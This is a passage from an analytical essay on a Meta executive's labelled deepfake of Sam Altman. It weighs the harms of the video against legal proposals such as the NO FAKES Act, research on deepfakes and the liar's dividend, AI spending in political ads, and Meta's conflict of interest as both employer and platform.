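A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, could go further. It would create a national right in a person's voice and likeness, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown hadn't authorised. If the bill became law, Altman might be able to get the video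 removed without first persuading a California judge that it was an advertisement.

But on 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor when his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn tried to advance it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill was still a proposal a month before Wang posted the video.

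The argument about parody would also arise under the bill. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that a few senators raised First Amendment concerns before the committee voted, but expected to resolve them before the full Senate voted. A platform that receives a complaint has to decide whether the deepfake is satire, an advertisement or both, usually with less time and evidence than a court has.

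## Whether an obvious fake can still do harm

Wang's video was an obvious joke and probably did little harm, but it wasn't harmless. Whether or not it fooled anyone, it used a competitor's face to promote a product with no sign that he had agreed, and it made doing so look a little more normal.

The argument that the video is harmless fails even though its three premises are all at least partly true: the video deceives nobody, Altman is a powerful man who is used to such videos, and companies mock their competitors all the time.

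No published account reports a deceived viewer, though some people could have believed that Altman filmed the sketch himself. Even if nobody did, the video could have damaged his reputation, because people can think less of someone after watching a fake that they doubt. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, and in the Dutch one, a moderate Christian Democrat seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

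Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought less of both politicians after watching them, especially if they had supported them before. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

The result may not apply to Altman. Doubting a video isn't the same as recognising a joke, and some participants may have half believed what they saw. Being shown in a furry suit is also much less damaging than being shown giving an extremist speech. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that a fake is harmless just because most viewers see through it.

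Altman is used to such videos, but he may not like them. Landymore reports in *Sora 2 Is Generating Videos That Brutally Mock Sam Altman* that when Sora users began mocking him in October 2025, he commented, "Not sure what to make of this". His power makes him harder to hurt, since he can answer a joke in front of a huge audience or hire lawyers. But people usually defend mockery of the powerful on the grounds that critics have few other ways to hold them to account. Wang, a senior executive at one of the world's richest companies, has plenty of other ways to criticise OpenAI.

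Mocking competitors is ordinary too. In Apple's "Get a Mac" advertisements of the 2000s, one actor played a stuffy PC and another a relaxed Mac, and the PC always came off worse. But Apple didn't use Bill Gates's face. The custom of mocking competitors justifies Wang's joke about OpenAI, but not his use of a deepfake of Altman to make it.

### Four kinds of harm

The three premises deal mainly with deception and hurt feelings. A deepfake can also do harm by taking something of value from the person shown, or by weakening the norm against using people's faces without asking.

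| Harm | Did Wang's video plausibly cause it? | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving viewers | Slightly, if at all | Viewers who say they thought Altman had taken part or approved |
| Demeaning the person shown | Mildly | An objection from Altman, or a lower opinion of him among people randomly chosen to watch the clip |
| Taking the value of their identity | Probably, though the amount may be small | Data showing that the clip brought users to Muse, or the fee Altman would charge for such an appearance |
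| Weakening the norm against using faces without asking | Probably, to a small degree | Other executives copying Wang, or surveys in which fewer people object than before |

A fake can demean someone without deceiving anybody. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped Sora's users from recreating Martin Luther King Jr. after "disrespectful" depictions of him (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). King died in 1968, so few viewers can have thought that he had made new videos. Punto Informatico mentions that Scarlett Johansson often appears in sexualised AI images, and labelling them as fake would hardly make them less degrading. Wang's video is very mild by comparison, since it makes Altman look silly in the kind of costume many executives would wear voluntarily.

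Most of the political deepfakes in a Purdue University database were not intended to mislead either, according to an analysis described in Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes*. Some were absurd satire, others promoted causes or taught viewers about deepfakes, and many tried to improve a candidate's reputation. This helps Wang, because it places his video in a large and often harmless group. But a test based only on deception would miss any other harm these videos do.

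Wang's video most clearly risked harming Altman by taking the value of his identity. The joke depended on his face, and Muse got the publicity. Altman lost the chance to refuse or to name a price, even though he would probably never have sold Meta this appearance. Someone can wrong you by using something of yours without permission, even if you had no other plans for it. A neighbour who parks in your empty driveway without asking may not inconvenience you, but it was still up to you whether to lend the space. Altman's loss was real but small, and much smaller than it would be for an actor who makes a living by selling appearances.

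### Dismissing genuine recordings

Deepfakes can also mislead people about real videos. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that Travis Ridout, a political scientist who helps run a project that tracks political advertising, fears a broader loss of trust in which voters decide to believe nothing.

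In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a politician's real scandal through text or video, and some then read a response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. Among those who learned about the scandal through text, the false denial reduced opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to around 32% to 34%, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. The denial mostly failed against video, although a version that blamed political opponents had some success in one study.

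Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result with 182 participants, mostly students and recruited largely through German-language social media. Each participant watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and was told of an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology from the politician or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the two politicians 4.39 and 4.07 after the lie, but 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Those who read the lie were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the footage.

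These findings conflict less than they seem to. Grohmann and colleagues compared lying with apologising, and an apology confirms that the politician did something wrong. Schiff and colleagues didn't include an apology in their video experiments. In the German experiment, lying raised the leadership score by 1.22 points on average, but only 0.20 of that came through a stronger belief that the video was fake. Much of the rest may be because admitting guilt lowers the score.

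Neither study tested whether seeing many deepfakes makes the lie more effective, because the researchers varied the politician's response, not the number of fakes participants had seen. Such an effect is plausible, though, and the Brookings article suggests that false claims could work better as people become more aware of deepfakes. Some viewers doubt real videos even without a politician's prompting. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) reports that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when they showed a politician from the viewer's own party in a scandal.

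One labelled clip of a man in a furry suit adds almost nothing to this problem. If it adds anything, it may benefit Altman, because the many fakes of him could make it easier for him to disown a genuine recording. That would harm people who want to know what he really said.

### Whether people still object

Punto Informatico writes that indignation at AI content showing real people has become "background noise", and gives political advertising as its example. The Wesleyan Media Project, which Ridout helps run, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. For the 2026 midterms, it had found 33 advertisements and about $20 million of spending by May, and at least 164 advertisements and just under $80 million by early September, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By 11 October the count was 220 and the spending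 more than $137 million. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, put total spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements.

These sums don't measure spending on deepfakes, because the Wesleyan count covers any advertisement made at least partly with AI. Rogelberg notes that the AI may only replace stock footage of something like a handshake. The project also counts the money spent on showing an advertisement, so one AI-generated handshake can add that whole amount to the total. But the count misses advertisements in which nobody noticed or disclosed the AI.

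Some of the advertisements were deepfakes. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Talarico replied that "they are lying about a candidate in this race". In *Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026), 43% of voters said that AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign. The true share may be higher, because people who never realized they had been fooled couldn't report it.

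PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which political actors were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and public to react badly, but PolitiFact sees signs that this is changing. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery was a "really normalizing force". Wang is far less prominent than a president, but he could have a similar influence on the technology industry.

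Voters don't seem to have accepted the practice. In a survey of 1,568 likely voters for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% considered it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 93% still did when the video disclosed the use of AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*). Yet only 27% of the 220 advertisements in the Wesleyan count had a disclaimer (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

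People who see such videos every day may therefore complain less about them and still think they are wrong. In July, people objected loudly to Muse Image's use of public Instagram accounts, and Meta admitted that the feature had "missed the mark", as Miller (2026) reported in *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*.

Disclosure changed the survey result by only two points, which suggests that a label doesn't make a deepfake acceptable. But the survey covered invented statements in election campaigns, and people might well object less to a chief executive in a mascot costume. Julie Sweet of the consultants' association said the voters' message was not to deceive them. If deception is their main concern, many of them would probably forgive Wang's joke.

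### An executive on his employer's platform

Before Wang, Elon Musk had also shared a synthetic video of an opponent on his own company's platform. In July 2024 Musk, the owner of X, reposted a fake campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice had Kamala Harris call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Harris had just begun her presidential campaign against Donald Trump, whom Musk had endorsed. The video's creator had labelled it a parody, but Musk's post didn't mention that and called the video "amazing". X's rules prohibited synthetic media likely to deceive people and cause harm. Two days later, after Harris's campaign and others had criticised him, Musk pointed out that the video was a parody.

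Wang's post was better than Musk's in important ways. It carried a label, its scene was absurd, and it gave voters no false impression of a candidate. Musk's post was better in one way, because it was part of a political argument, which deserves more protection than promoting an app. But both men posted on platforms where their own companies decide what breaks the rules.

If Altman wanted Instagram to remove the video, he would have to ask Meta, a competitor, whose staff would have to judge a post by one of their most senior colleagues. Even if they treated Wang as they would anyone else, Altman would have little reason to trust their decision.

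No published evidence suggests that Meta gave Wang special treatment. He apparently followed the labelling rule, and in 2019 Meta left up an Instagram deepfake by two artists in which its own chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seemed to boast of controlling billions of people's stolen data. A closer test would be for an OpenAI executive to post a labelled deepfake of Zuckerberg dressed as one of OpenAI's Dots to advertise them. If Instagram removed that video and kept Wang's, Meta would find it hard to rebut a charge of favouritism.

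Wang's position also affects what users consider acceptable. Hutchinson (2026) reported on 19 October, in *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed*, that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had said the company was actively trying to combat the replication of AI content. Wang's joke was original, so it probably wasn't what Mosseri had in mind. Still, when an executive of the company that writes the rules posts a deepfake of a competitor, users can reasonably conclude that the company sees nothing wrong with it.

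Wang's defenders can fairly reply that a labelled joke by a named person is much more accountable than an anonymous fake. Altman knows whom to contact or sue, and a reporter could ask Meta about the video and get an answer. By contrast, Mia Goth's representatives had to complain repeatedly about a fan page. Instagram would have far fewer problems if every deepfake on it came with a label and a well-known name.

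But a name only makes someone accountable if somebody else can judge what they did. Meta both employs Wang and runs the platform, and its spokesperson defended him. That leaves the courts, which are slow and expensive, and the public, which may have tired of the subject. Wang's name also weakens the norm against such videos, because a chief AI officer can make the practice respectable in a way an anonymous account can't. Meta could reduce its conflict of interest by sending complaints about its own executives' posts to outside reviewers, such as the Oversight Board, which already reviews its decisions about other people's posts.
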